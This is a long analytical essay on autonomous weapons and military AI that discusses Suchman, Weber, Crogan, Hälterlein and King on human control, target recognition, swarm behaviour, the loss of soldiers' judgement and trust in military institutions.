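Suchman and Weber turn to feminist work in science and technology studies for an alternative to the self-directing individual. Their main source is Karen Barad, a theoretical physicist turned philosopher, who holds that people and things get their boundaries and abilities from their relations, rather than existing before they enter into them. Suchman calls this starting point "slightly mind-bending" in a 2013 talk, which she published as *Feminist Research at the Digital/Material Boundary* (2016), but her examples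 there make it easier to follow.

One of Suchman's examples is MERTZ, a sociable robot that researchers at MIT placed in a lobby for a week so that passers-by would talk to it. The researchers wanted to know how well it recognised faces and words. Suchman instead studied a phone video made by one group of visitors. In it, the visitors exaggerated their expressions, repeated themselves and did whatever else they could to keep the exchange going. MERTZ could hold a conversation partly because of these efforts, which did not appear in the researchers' graphs.

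Her darker example comes from gambling. The anthropologist Natasha Schüll found that designers of gambling machines kept reducing the movement needed for each bet, shaped the chairs so that players could sit for hours, and adjusted the software to each player's tempo. The players she interviewed wanted to reach a "zone" in which they lost track of time and money. A person who can think clearly about money at home finds it much harder at the machine, because the configuration leaves less room for thinking even though the person's brain hasn't changed.

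Both abilities, to converse and to deliberate, vary with the arrangement of people and machines. Agency is an *effect* of a configuration in this sense, and one can check the claim by changing the arrangement and seeing what people and machines can then do. The argument about weapons doesn't need Barad's stronger, metaphysical thesis that individuals do not exist before their relations.

MERTZ also shows why friendly trials make a machine look better than it is. Visitors in a lobby adapt to the robot to help it succeed, whereas Suchman notes in her UN briefing that opponents in combat work hard to defeat any assumption about how they will behave.

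### Judging the whole configuration

If abilities belong to configurations, then whether to trust a weapon depends on who will use it, with what data, under which orders and in how much time. Suppose two headquarters use the same program to propose targets, and 10 of every 100 proposals are wrong. At the first, analysts have an hour for each proposal and must find a second source, and they catch eight of the ten errors. At the second, they have 30 seconds and catch one. The first headquarters attacks two wrong targets and the second attacks nine. A certificate for the program would not reflect this difference, because the software would test as 90% accurate in both places.

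In *Meaningful human control and complex human-machine assemblages* (2024), Jens Hälterlein and Weber apply the argument to the Future Combat Air System, a planned European network of crewed fighters, drones and shared data. A working group that included the manufacturer Airbus and a German research institute maintained that an informed and accountable operator could stay in control of such a network, and a software demonstrator shows what that control might look like.

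In the demonstrator's scenario, drones search for enemy air defences. The operator sees an aerial picture with two vehicles marked. The software labels one of them a Russian SA-22 air-defence system, with a probability of 83%, and draws red squares round what it identifies as a cannon and a radar. Green ticks appear beside the rules of engagement and signals intelligence, and the operator can click buttons to review or investigate. The display is meant to let people confirm the target and understand why the software picked it.

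Hälterlein and Weber argue that operators must either investigate every vehicle, and lose most of the speed that justified the automation, or take the output on trust. The red squares help less than they seem to, because the operator still can't tell how the software identified the shape as a radar, or how it concluded that this radar and this cannon belong to an SA-22.

They also point to the threshold, the probability below which the software leaves a vehicle unmarked. Somebody has to set one because the software cannot show everything on a busy road. A lower threshold hides fewer real targets but produces more false alarms. In the demonstrator, the second vehicle scored 79%. A threshold of 80% would have removed it from the list of probable targets, and the operator would have decided about the first vehicle without knowing that an engineer's setting had already excluded the second. Assessing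 only whether the operator is trustworthy, or only whether the classifier is, will miss this.

The same approach exposes a flaw in a common sales argument, that autonomous weapons spare their operators dilemmas. *Crossing the line*, a 2014 post on the geographer Derek Gregory's blog Geographical Imaginations, relayed a report from an arms fair in Tel Aviv. The blog is openly hostile to the Israeli arms industry, but it quotes the industry's own words. Itzhar Jona of Israel Aerospace Industries praised loitering munitions because the operator need not "deal with all sorts of dilemmas", and added that the drone can surprise an operator who isn't clear about its logic. Those dilemmas now fall to the people who wrote the drone's logic and to the officer who launched it, who may not understand what those people decided.

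Whole configurations are harder to evaluate than software alone. Software can go through thousands of test runs, but an arrangement that includes a particular staff, a particular set of orders and this month's intelligence is different every time. It is also hard to decide what to include. Suchman's later chapter in Bächle and Bareis's volume extends the frame as far as democratic governance, which is too much to assess before approving a missile. A workable limit might be to include anything that could change who gets killed if somebody altered it. That covers thresholds, time limits and rules of engagement but excludes most of politics.

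### Inseparable agency, separate responsibility

Suchman and Weber end by asking readers to recognise that human and machine agency are inseparable in present-day warfare. They also want law, politics and ethics to identify which part of that agency is human and who is responsible. These demands look hard to combine. If no part of an arrangement acts alone, it is unclear why a commander should answer for a killing that the whole arrangement produced, and a defence lawyer could use the first demand to argue that the commander should not.

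Suchman and Weber treat the machine as one part of a human arrangement and still want the central human actors held to account, because each position protects against a different mistake. If people think of the machine as an independent agent, they may let it make the decision and then blame it for the result. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, notes that many ethicists do see such systems as independent agents, which leads some of them to fear killings for which nobody is responsible. Treating the machine as part of a human arrangement removes the assumption behind that fear. But on its own, this view would spread responsibility so thinly that no court could assign it. Suchman (2018), in *Openings*, explains that any hope of holding the central human actors to account rests on legal and moral norms. She regards the laws of war as partial and fragile, but also as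 the best available means of limiting killing.

Suchman and Weber model their approach on feminist scholarship that questions a distinction while taking its effects seriously. For example, a historian can show that societies have divided men's and women's work very differently and still measure the pay gap, because a division that people made can still determine what they earn. Suchman and Weber treat the line between a responsible human and a machine the same way. People draw that line, and they should draw it carefully because so much depends on it.

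The two demands are consistent, because one concerns how an action comes about and the other concerns who must answer for it. In the robot-assisted surgery that Suchman describes, for example, the surgeon sits at a console while instruments and other staff work on the patient across the room. No one there could perform the operation alone, but the hospital can still put a named surgeon in charge, and an inquiry into a death can also examine the robot's maker.

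Although the position is consistent, the claim that agency is shared does not establish where to draw the line of responsibility. The reasons for drawing it round humans have to come from elsewhere, such as people's ability to explain why they acted, understand a reproach and change what they do. Hälterlein and Weber also insist that the relation between people and machines is asymmetrical, because a machine registers only the small part of human behaviour that its programming allows for. But eight years after Weber's chapter with Suchman, they still described it as an "open question" how to conceive of human responsibility once humans are inseparable from the network around them.

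Some military ethicists arrive at human responsibility with less theory. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 chapter, presents AI as the latest step, after artillery, strategic bombing and stand-off missiles, in a long effort to distance those who use force from those who suffer it. On this account, AI speeds up the trend without changing the moral structure of war. Suchman and Weber could accept this history, but they would add that an arrangement which leaves an officer only four seconds and a green tick to go on changes what she can fairly answer for, even if the moral rules are the same. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief on AI in targeting, supports them on this point. It treats the spread of agency across many places and networked systems as a fundamental legal and ethical challenge, and warns against handling it as a technical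 problem with a straightforward fix.

A more awkward objection for Suchman and Weber follows from their own configuration argument. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people can use such systems to extend their own will, and can keep control and responsibility when they do. A commander might see a lone enemy warship on an empty sea and launch a missile that will find it ten seconds later. Nobody intervenes after launch. But if agency belongs to the whole arrangement, the arrangement includes her judgement before launch, and it is hard to say what a button for stopping the missile would add.

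Suchman's best answer is that a lawful judgement has to fit the situation at the moment of the attack. Very little can change on an empty sea in ten seconds, but a drone that circles a town for six hours will fly over people its commander never saw. This answer works, but it makes control a matter of degree, depending on how much can change between activation and attack. That is hard to reconcile with Suchman's view that a weapon either is autonomous or isn't. In CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), by contrast, the central question was how much autonomy to allow, and the first thing to examine was the relationship between the human and the machine. The think tank's approach fits the configuration argument better than Suchman's own definition does. Her strict definition is still useful in a treaty, because diplomats can ban a category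 of weapon more easily than a degree of autonomy.

### The 2016 briefing: why distinction resists code

The configuration argument criticises how people think about all military automation. Suchman's 2016 UN briefing covers only weapons that select human beings as targets, but it reaches a much stronger conclusion, that such weapons violate the laws of war and governments should prohibit them. Her case has five premises, and she presents it as resting on evidence about how people apply rules rather than on a moral principle.

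1. An attack on people is lawful only if the attacker distinguishes combatants from civilians.
2. Applying that rule takes *situational awareness*, a grasp of who and what is present, and what is happening, sufficient to act lawfully and sensibly. The rule presupposes this ability and cannot spell it out.
3. A machine can follow a rule only if its designers have specified, without ambiguity, the conditions that trigger it.
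4. Nobody has a definition of a civilian that engineers could turn into a recognition algorithm. The 1977 Protocol's negative definition is no help, and the 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense.
5. Research has produced no evidence of progress in giving machines situational awareness in an open and unpredictable environment.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which comes from Suchman's earlier research on how people use plans and instructions. Imagine a patrol that sees a man digging beside a road at night. He may be burying a bomb or clearing an irrigation ditch, and the rule of distinction doesn't specify how to tell which. A soldier who applies the rule well might know that farmers in the district water their fields after dark, notice that the man hasn't tried to hide his lamp, or ask the interpreter. Nobody could list all such considerations in advance, and the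 rule's drafters didn't try. Suchman calls this lack of detail "strategic vagueness" and counts it as a strength of rules, because it lets one general sentence guide conduct in situations the drafters never imagined.

She also warns against the phrase "sense, think and act", which roboticists use for what their machines do. It fits a robot on an assembly line, where engineers have arranged everything to suit its sensors and a mistake doesn't kill anyone. It seems to fit a soldier in a village as well, so using it for both makes them look more alike than they are.

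The fifth premise describes the state of research in 2016, and it justifies putting the burden of proof on those who want to field such weapons, as Suchman does. She goes further and says that the problem is at best unsolved and, in her own view, unsolvable. To show that it is unsolvable, she needs the third premise to hold for every possible machine, and this is the most doubtful step in the argument.

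Machine learning is the obvious difficulty. Engineers train an image classifier by supplying labelled pictures, and the program adjusts itself until its answers match the labels, so nobody has to write down the conditions for calling something a truck. A machine might likewise pick out civilians although nobody has defined one. Suchman replies, in a footnote, that learning systems still depend on data in specified formats, while a person can take account of anything that turns out to matter. Engineers have widened those formats a good deal since then, and even the European demonstrator combines a camera picture with signals intelligence. A better reply would be that somebody has to label the training examples. To label the digging man correctly, they would need to know what he was doing, and if investigators never found out, the program will learn from a guess.

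### Ships, radars and people in streets

Suchman's critics can accept that attacks on people require awareness and still deny that every weapon needs much of it. Geographical Imaginations quotes a *New York Times* account of a trial off southern California. The crew of a B-1 bomber launched an experimental anti-ship missile and directed it for half the journey. The missile then broke off communication, chose among three ships without human oversight and struck a 260-foot unmanned freighter. The Pentagon classed the missile as semi-autonomous. Gubrud called it "artificial intelligence outside human control", and Scharre thought it fair to ask whether it crossed the line.

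Whatever its label, such a missile has an easier task than a weapon that hunts people. An enemy warship is a lawful target because of what it is, so recognising the ship settles most of the question of whether the law allows an attack. Suchman means her argument to apply here, since her definition covers vehicles with people in them, but the argument is weaker in this case. Programmers may be able to specify some lawful targets in code even though nobody can define a civilian in code. A weapon could attack only the few things it recognises with high confidence. The 1977 Protocol also requires such restraint, since under it attackers must treat a person of doubtful status as a civilian.

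Some awareness is necessary even at sea. The warship may have surrendered, or a hospital ship may be sailing beside it, and an enemy who knows what the missile is designed to detect can build a decoy. These problems are smaller and rarer than in a town, and a commander can reduce them by choosing when and where to use the missile.

In The Signal's interview *Terminators* (2025), the journalist paraphrases Suchman as saying that these weapons shoot whatever their makers have trained them to shoot, and that using them against obvious military targets such as tanks is very different from using them against people in crowded streets. If the paraphrase is fair, her argument seems to support a ban on weapons that select people but could allow some that select military equipment.

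Suchman also makes the human task of identifying a legitimate target harder than the law does. In 2018 she described one as an opponent who is engaged in combat and poses an "imminent threat". Soldiers are often ordered to attack only such opponents, particularly when they operate among civilians. But the laws of war generally permit attacks on members of the enemy's armed forces who pose no immediate threat, unless they have surrendered or are too wounded or sick to fight. An attacker in a war between uniformed armies therefore has to judge intentions less often than Suchman implies. Her description is much more accurate for fighters without uniforms, because an attacker may be able to identify them only by what they are doing.

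### Soldiers who cannot tell either

Arkin's supporters would add that soldiers often lack situational awareness too. Suchman agrees, and gives three reasons why the judgement has become harder for people: irregular wars have no clear battle zones or visible combatants, military networks carry more noise along with more information, and automation has shortened the time people have to assess a situation.

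American drone strikes are her main example. In 2012 John Brennan, then President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, suggested that no earlier weapon had let its users better distinguish a member of al-Qaeda from an innocent civilian. Suchman contrasts this with an estimate by Ben Emmerson, a UN special rapporteur, that drone strikes had killed at least 400 civilians in Pakistan since 2004, along with 200 other people who were probably non-combatants. Officials thought the true figures were higher. The totals may include people who died because they were near the intended target, so they can't be used to work out how often operators misidentified somebody. Still, they show that long observation through a good camera, with a human making every decision, fell well short of the precision Brennan claimed.

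This evidence weakens the simple version of Suchman's case, in which people have the awareness that machines lack, but it supports the configuration argument. The drone crews were human, and they judged badly at least partly because the arrangement they worked in gave them a view from above, a set of suspicions and no way to ask anyone on the ground. Putting a person in the loop doesn't give them the abilities of a soldier who can talk to the man with the spade.

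Arkin would compare the error rates of people and machines and use whichever does better. Suchman concludes that the arrangement should change so that people have the time and information to judge, which she says limits how far automation can go. She treats "human-machine teaming", the military's favoured compromise, as effective only where designers preserve that time. Her conclusion fits her third reason well, since if automation has left people too little time, it makes little sense to automate further. It answers the first two less well. If the enemy wears no uniform, slowing the attack down won't change that, and the remedy may be to hold fire, whether a person or a machine is aiming.

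### After ten years of better perception

Suchman's argument still holds although machine vision has improved greatly since 2016, because better sensors would also fail to identify fighters without uniforms. Better object recognition helps most with tanks and radars, where her argument was already weakest. Hälterlein and Weber make much the same point about the European demonstrator. They can see how software might mark two vehicles on an open site with fairly high confidence, but find it hard to imagine a trustworthy output of that kind about human combatants without a deeper understanding of the situation.

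Suchman has kept her position but stated it a little more cautiously. In 2016 she thought the problem unsolvable. Two years later she wrote that artificial intelligences lack the necessary comprehension and judgement "now and for the foreseeable future", a prediction that could turn out wrong. Her more recent work has moved towards the data and institutions behind target recognition, including the Pentagon's Project Maven. The title of her interview with the communication scholar Caja Thimm, *There is no such thing as a machine that acts outside of relations with humans* (2024), returns to the claim of the 2016 chapter.

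Technical progress is less likely to undermine that claim than the one about code. If a future system could describe the scene by the road as well as an experienced soldier could, premise five would be false and the argument for a ban would need revising. But somebody would still have chosen the system's threshold, supplied its picture of the enemy and decided how long the operator had to object.

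## Crogan: delegation weakens military judgement

Giving an operator time to object helps only if she can still recognise what is wrong. Crogan argues in *Visions of swarming robots* that as an army hands more of its fighting to machines, its people may gradually lose the judgement they need to supervise those machines. Technical progress would not answer this objection, because the better a machine works, the less practice soldiers get at doing its job.

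The chapter examines one proposal in detail, Scharre's *The Coming Swarm*, together with a conference presentation on the same theme from the same year. Crogan calls the thinking in the proposal a kind of "voluntary stupidity", using "stupidity" in a sense he takes from Stiegler, not simply as an insult.

### Stiegler on reflection and stupidity

Stiegler starts from Aristotle, who held that plants feed and reproduce, animals also perceive and move, and humans also reason. Stiegler reads these levels as states that a person moves between rather than as fixed ranks. People can reflect, but they do it only some of the time. A driver who arrives home with no memory of the journey has perceived and reacted competently without reflecting.

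Reflection also depends on other people. We reason with the language, arguments and knowledge that our group already has, and sometimes we change them. Reflection depends on objects too, because books, maps and tools preserve what earlier people learned. Stiegler takes this idea from the anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan, who thought that human evolution had largely continued outside the body, with the hammer improving on the fist and the book on memory.

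It follows that purely human intelligence doesn't exist. An officer using a field manual and a radar screen is already thinking with the help of equipment. Crogan therefore asks which combinations of people and machines leave room for reflection, rather than complaining that machines are replacing people. He wants societies to choose deliberately among these combinations.

Stupidity, in this sense, means giving up a chance to reflect, regardless of ability or knowledge. Crogan applies the word to military planners, who he thinks ignored debates they must have known about, and to the kind of war they propose, in which soldiers would have fewer occasions to think. Readers can check his accusation against the planners by reading what they wrote, but his claim about future soldiers is a prediction.

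Crogan fears the loss of a soldier's capacity to hold back, which a common example from the philosophy of war illustrates. A soldier comes across an enemy who is washing and has no weapon to hand. The laws of war normally permit him to shoot, but some soldiers have refused. Crogan follows the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, who thinks such a soldier is asking himself what he will become if he fires. Stiegler would say that the soldier has interrupted his own automatic behaviour. Crogan objects that Scharre leaves out this capacity when he compares the coordinated movements of a combat squad to those of a wolf pack.

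Arkin's ethical governor would not supply this restraint either, because it permits any shot that is lawful and required by orders. An army may not want its soldiers to hesitate, since the man they spare may kill somebody the next day. But a machine could obey the law perfectly and still never show such restraint.

### Ants, wolves and wars

Swarm robotics relies on *emergence*, in which a group behaves in a way that no member's rules describe. The ants that Scharre takes as a model are the standard example. Suppose ten ants each leave one scent mark every time they come home. The short route takes one minute there and back, and the long route takes two. If five ants take each route, after two minutes the short one has ten marks and the long one has five. Most later ants therefore follow the stronger scent along the short route.

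The same rule can also go wrong. If nine of the first ten ants happen to take the long route, that route has nine marks after two minutes and the short one has two. Later ants may then follow the long route, and the colony can settle on it even though every ant has obeyed its rule.

Suppose that armed drones fly towards any place where other drones report a target, and that more reports attract more drones. One drone misidentifies a bus as an army truck. Nearby drones approach, detect the same shape, make the same mistake and add their own reports, and soon half the swarm is over the bus. Testing one drone by itself would show how often it misidentifies buses, but not how the swarm multiplies the error.

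Crogan objects to the animal comparison partly on grounds of honesty. Scharre built on *Swarming and the Future of Conflict* (2000) by John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military. Arquilla and Ronfeldt warn that military swarming cannot closely copy the animal kind, but then compare ant raids with human wars and German submarine tactics with wolf packs. Crogan complains that they give no reason for the warning and then ignore it.

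Crogan is wrong that Arquilla and Ronfeldt give no reason. Hälterlein (2025), in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, finds one in their worry about losing "topsight", an overview of the whole fight. Animals swarm without it, but Arquilla and Ronfeldt feared that a military force without it would waste its efforts or fail to decide anything, so they wanted somebody to keep it. In Scharre's account, robot swarms also stay under human direction.

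Crogan's moral point still holds after this correction. States decide to go to war, and they have signed treaties to make it rarer and less destructive. If ants "make war" too, war begins to look like a fact of nature for which nobody is responsible. The abstract of his related paper, *Soldiers, Planks, Insects and Robots*, describes how the word "war" shifts between a political meaning and an instinctual one. He is just as critical of people who excuse cruelty as animal behaviour. In both a machete massacre and a long-distance drone strike, people chose to use the tools they had.

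Hälterlein makes a more practical version of the objection, which holds even if nobody equates soldiers with ants. Engineers copy the simple rules of natural swarms because flexible behaviour emerges from them, but the same rules also make a swarm unpredictable. When the Pentagon tested 103 small Perdix drones in 2016, a few appeared to crash and the others rearranged themselves to keep covering the area, as a buyer would want. That same year the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that it would be hard to know beforehand whether a swarm's adaptations would help or harm a mission.

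Nobody yet knows how often real swarms would adapt badly. Hälterlein works from public documents, including manufacturers' claims that he advises readers not to take at face value. A 2020 policy report he cites called the technology brittle and not yet operational. His argument gives good reason to expect surprises from a swarm, but it doesn't estimate how frequent or serious they would be.

### A battlefield without civilians

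Scharre illustrated his presentation with simple animated maps, which reminded Crogan of strategy games. In one sequence, robot boats surround a group of warships and swarm towards approaching enemy vessels. In another, ground robots advance inland ahead of armoured personnel carriers and eliminate enemy units. Crogan notes that the maps show no villages, temples, farmers, fishers, or buses taking people to weddings or football matches. He adds in a footnote that one image, of autonomous helicopters evacuating wounded American soldiers, is fully realistic.

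Military briefings have always used symbols on maps, as Crogan acknowledges, so the pictures alone prove little. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have made pictures too, such as *Slaughterbots*, a widely shared 2017 video in which tiny drones use face recognition to find and kill civilians. The video, which Weber discusses in *Artificial intelligence and the socio-technical imaginary*, is no better as evidence of how armies will use swarms. Weber also questions the common idea that drones can be autonomous machines free of human influence.

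Crogan's more serious criticism of the written report is that it contains no substantial discussion of how a swarm would tell combatants from civilians. The omission matters little for the boats but a great deal for robots moving inland. Scharre's later War on the Rocks article on commanding swarms shows how easy the problem is to overlook. In it, he admires the scattered paratroopers of D-Day, who could manage with guidance as simple as "run to the sounds of gunfire and shoot anyone not dressed like you".

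Taken literally, that order covers every farmer in Normandy. The paratroopers knew without being told that it didn't mean farmers. Scharre was making a point about decentralised command, not proposing a rule for robots. But a simple order works for soldiers partly because they can fill in what it leaves out, and a designer who gives a machine an equally simple rule has to supply what it leaves out some other way.

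The report also leaves out a dispute inside the armed forces. David Kilcullen, who advised General David Petraeus in Iraq, belonged to a school of strategists who thought an army defeats insurgents by winning over the local population. Many of them thought drone strikes made that harder. By 2014, people had also been protesting for years against strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, including "signature strikes" on unidentified people whose behaviour fitted a pattern. Crogan thinks the omission of both the dispute and the protests "seems calculated".

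A simpler explanation is that Scharre was writing about a different kind of war. He was worried about rival states with many missiles, and a battle between fleets involves no local population to win over. It was fair to limit his subject this way, but armies use the weapons they have in whatever war they must fight. According to Hälterlein, the Israeli army used a drone swarm against Hamas in May 2021 to search for targets and relay information. One of the first swarms used in combat therefore flew over Gaza, one of the most crowded places in the world. This makes the omission serious, whether or not it was deliberate.

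### Wars too fast to follow

Crogan argues against Scharre using Scharre's own warning of a "flash war". In an invented example of how such a war might start, two rival navies surround their ships with robot boats and give them three sensible rules: approach any boat that approaches, switch on targeting radar if it comes within a kilometre, and fire if its radar locks on. A current pushes one boat off course, and a boat on the other side moves to meet it. Once they are within a kilometre of each other, both switch on their radars and then fire. Each boat has followed rules that its own navy tested, and neither government decided to attack.

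In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, Scharre compares flash wars to the "flash crashes" that have already happened in financial markets, where programs trade within milliseconds, too fast for people to step in. A stock exchange can halt trading and cancel some of the trades afterwards, but nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Scharre asks how anyone would end a war fought at that speed.

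Crogan doubts that supervisors could follow such events in time. Scharre's proposal partly answers this doubt, because the machines could move at their own speed but would need a person's approval before firing. Crogan's claim that the report advocates delegating killing to a swarm is unfair, because the report calls for human control over the use of force.

But Scharre also wants people to control movements that might escalate a crisis, even though his proposal hands movement over to the machines. In the example, the boats' movements had brought the two sides close to war before either fired. To control such movements, a supervisor would have to recognise which of several hundred small manoeuvres an enemy might take for an attack. Scharre admitted in 2015 that researchers still had to find out how to show operators the state of a swarm without overwhelming them. Operators would also need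 training, he wrote, to know when to intervene and when intervening would make things worse.

Waiting for approval also has a military disadvantage. In the interview, Scharre says he fears that armies will feel pressure to match a faster opponent even if that opponent's machines make bad decisions.

Hälterlein goes further than Crogan, arguing that neither a supervisor nor careful programming can eliminate the risk of unintended attacks, because any small change may have an unforeseeable effect on the whole swarm. But no weapon is free of risk, and a commander can limit harm that she cannot predict. She may not know which way ten armed boats will turn, but if each carries two missiles, they can fire at most twenty. She can also restrict where and for how long they operate. Such limits work well against accidental damage but less well against escalation, since one missile may be enough to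 cause it.

### Skills that nobody practises

Crogan predicts that armies will lose skill if robots carry out many of their engagements. Soldiers learn by fighting, and armies turn those lessons into doctrine and training. With fewer soldiers gaining that experience, doctrine would have less to draw on. Some technique would be lost, but Crogan is more concerned about subtler skills: telling an enemy from a bystander, knowing whom to believe, and choosing a response that fits both the situation and the rules of engagement. *The Coming Swarm* expects supervisors to contribute "common sense". Crogan finds this shockingly inadequate, and his argument implies that supervisors would no longer get the combat experience on which such common sense depends.

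Soldiers can also learn these things from exercises, as many do who serve for years without seeing combat. An army could keep practising skills that it has handed over to machines, much as pilots rehearse emergencies in a simulator. Soldiers also learn bad lessons in combat, as suggested by the link between anger and mistreatment of civilians in the survey from Iraq that Arkin cites. How much judgement is lost also depends on the task. Sailors don't learn to recognise civilians by shooting down missiles, so a navy that automates this task gives up little of the judgement that Crogan has in mind.

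Crogan measured none of this, and direct evidence is still scarce. The US Army has experimented for several years with generative AI in planning and command exercises, but Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, call its effect on human thinking and decisions "unexplored". *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment that compares future officers at West Point with members of the public, examines how people respond to a machine's advice, but not how years of such advice affect their skills. Nobody seems to have followed officers, intelligence analysts or drone crews for long enough to find out.

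Civilian research gives some support to the prediction. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects studies in which people who used AI for long periods lost skill, thought less critically and became worse at noticing problems. Experts also relied on it too heavily, especially just outside their speciality, as when an experienced programmer works in an unfamiliar language. An analyst who knows one war well and has just moved to another might be in a similar position.

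The paper also cites early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This is weak support for Crogan's claim, because brain activity during a task doesn't show that somebody has lost a skill, and essay writing doesn't involve decisions about killing. The finding that beginners who always have the tool never acquire the skill may be more relevant to armies, which have to train their supervisors from beginners.

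Military writers have begun to worry about this. Augier and Porchia, in *AI in Military Education*, warn of "cognitive offloading", in which people hand mental effort to AI and stop engaging with the problem. They want teachers to use AI in class in ways that keep students thinking. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, expects that within a decade more new officers will arrive from university less able to question an AI system's output. Both arguments rest on research about civilian students, and Ryan says more study is needed.

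Much of the work that armies have recently begun delegating belongs to the staff officers who plan combat. Crogan hardly discusses this work, because he pictured robots replacing the soldiers who fight. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes a brigade staff who talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes while software transcribed them. Half an hour later, an AI tool had drafted the brigade's order in the correct format. The officers had still done the tactical thinking, so the tool mainly saved them writing.

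In a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base, the software went further and did the planning itself. *The Machine Staff*, published in War on the Rocks, reports that it produced plans in under a minute and that 97% of its solutions counted as viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes and reached 48%. The comparison favours the software, since the vendor had cleaned up the data beforehand and the trial lasted only two weeks. Even so, the trial is evidence against assuming that delegating a task must make the result worse.

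The same trial also shows where Crogan's worry is reasonable. One of the operators called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. The results were similar in an experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College, reported in Small Wars Journal. AI sped up mission analysis, but people had to check whether the results were realistic and make the final judgement. Those people learned to judge plans by making them, so if software writes the first drafts for the next fifteen years, it is unclear who will be able to finish them.

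One reply is that people will develop other skills instead, and Crogan himself expects some re-skilling. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which draws on the philosopher Shannon Vallor, suggests that officers who delegate technical work could become better at judgement and self-examination. Scharre similarly wants people to think about the mission while robots perform the tasks within it, as he says in *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, an interview in the magazine Army AL&T. But the 2026 paper concedes that there is no sure way to stop a narrow skill from declining if people always delegate it first.

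The disagreement is about whether someone can learn to judge a mission without having done the tasks inside it, and an army could test that. It might train two groups of analysts to review proposed targets, one always using software and the other using it except for one day a week, when they would work by hand. After a year, both groups would review a set of proposals containing planted errors. If they caught equally many, Crogan's prediction would look doubtful, at least for that job. If the group that always used software missed more, a weekly day without it would be a simple remedy, and the army would have a reason to continue the practice even when the software was performing well.

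## Elliott and King: trust in institutions that use military AI

Analysts can't decide on their own to work one day a week without software. Their army would have to order the practice, pay for it and continue it even in years when the software performs so well that the practice seems pointless. Many other safeguards against bad targeting decisions also require someone other than the operator to arrange them in advance. Whether to trust a targeting system therefore depends partly on whether to trust the organisation that runs it.

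Elliott's *The Culture of AI* (2019) is, according to its publisher, more about how AI is already changing ordinary life than about super-robots that may arrive one day. For weapons, this is a reason to look at software that armed forces already use. The claim is too general to settle how far anyone should trust that software, and an older sociological theory is more useful for that question.

### Depending on what one cannot inspect

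The British sociologist Anthony Giddens set out the theory in *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990). He uses the term *expert system* for any body of technical or professional knowledge that organises part of people's surroundings, such as medicine, aviation or structural engineering. (In AI research, the term refers to a kind of computer program.) A woman who walks upstairs at home relies on an architect, a builder and building rules, none of which she has checked or could check without training.

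She does sometimes meet people who represent such systems, and Giddens calls these meetings *access points*. He suggests that a calm cabin crew probably reassures aeroplane passengers as much as any safety statistics. Passengers know the crew didn't build the engines, but the crew are the only part of the airline they can observe.

Giddens was writing about civilian life, and neither he nor Elliott extended the theory to a commander with a targeting system, but it describes her situation well. She sees a building marked on a screen with a probability beside it. She didn't collect the intercepts or the drone video, she hasn't seen the data the software was trained on, and she couldn't read its code. But she knows the intelligence officer who briefs her each morning and the software company's engineer, who sits two desks away. If they have been right before, answer her questions directly and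 admit when they are unsure, she will probably come to rely on what the screen shows.

She has learned mostly about the two people. The engineer may be honest and still not know how often the software is wrong in this district, because nobody has gone back to the bombed buildings to find out. Her trust would be better founded if somebody investigated strikes, recorded the errors and told the people who use the software next, even when the results embarrassed the army or the company. An outsider doesn't need to understand the software to ask whether an organisation does these things.

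The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguishes trust from confidence in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (1988). In his narrow sense, people *trust* when they could have done something else and know they may regret their choice, as when they buy a used car. They have *confidence* when they don't consider an alternative, as when they leave the house each morning without a weapon. People blame their own choice if trust turns out badly, but blame something outside themselves if confidence does.

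A headquarters can gradually shift from trust to confidence. In the first year, for example, a commander might compare the software's list of targets with one from her own analysts and choose between them. By the third year, the analysts have moved to other posts and only the software's list is left. She may depend on the software as much as before, but she no longer chooses to. If Luhmann is right, she will also be slower to see a wrongful strike as a result of her own choice.

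### What King found

For *AI, Automation, and War* (2025), Anthony King of the University of Exeter interviewed people who work with military AI in the armed forces, governments, think tanks and technology firms of the United States, Britain and Israel. Alnajar's review gives the number of interviewees as 126, while Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* gives it as 123.

In *Robot Wars*, the book's opening chapter, King complains that scholars who disagree about nearly everything else agree that AI is about to automate war. He thinks they rely on a few exceptional cases and assume the future they are trying to prove. One such case is AlphaDogfight, a set of simulated air battles in which a program called Falco beat a human pilot 5–0 in 2020. The simulation gave Falco perfect knowledge of its opponent's position. Falco also favoured head-on gunshots, which human pilots are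 not allowed to practise in training because they are too dangerous. Real pilots must also cope with cloud, mechanical failures and other aircraft that may be friendly. King reports that the US Air Force treated the trial as a lesson in how to help its pilots and had no plan to replace them.

King prefers to study what armed forces have done over the past two decades, and finds that they have used AI mainly to process data. *Digital Targeting* (King, 2024) makes this argument with two cases. In Liverpool in late 2020, the British Army used data to target mass Covid testing at people without symptoms. In 2022, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used AI to process data and helped Ukraine's forces identify Russian targets, many of which artillery or rockets then hit. King's book extends the argument to planning and cyber operations. King writes that in Ukraine the president and his generals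 still make all the decisions.

The Liverpool and Ukraine cases involve similar data processing but require very different amounts of trust. If bad data led testers to the wrong street in Liverpool, some people took a test they didn't need. An army that attacks the wrong building because of bad data may kill everyone inside, and it may never learn of its mistake. A good record in work like the Liverpool testing is therefore a poor reason to depend on the same methods in war.

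King's interviews are good evidence of how armed forces organise this work, since few outsiders see it, but weaker evidence of how well it goes. Officers have reasons to say that they remain in command, and companies have reasons to say that their products work. In Giddens's terms, the interviewees are access points, so King's readers are in much the same position as the commander with her engineer. King acknowledges that he chose three Western or Westernised powers partly because he could get access to them more easily than to Russia or China, and he calls his findings provisional.

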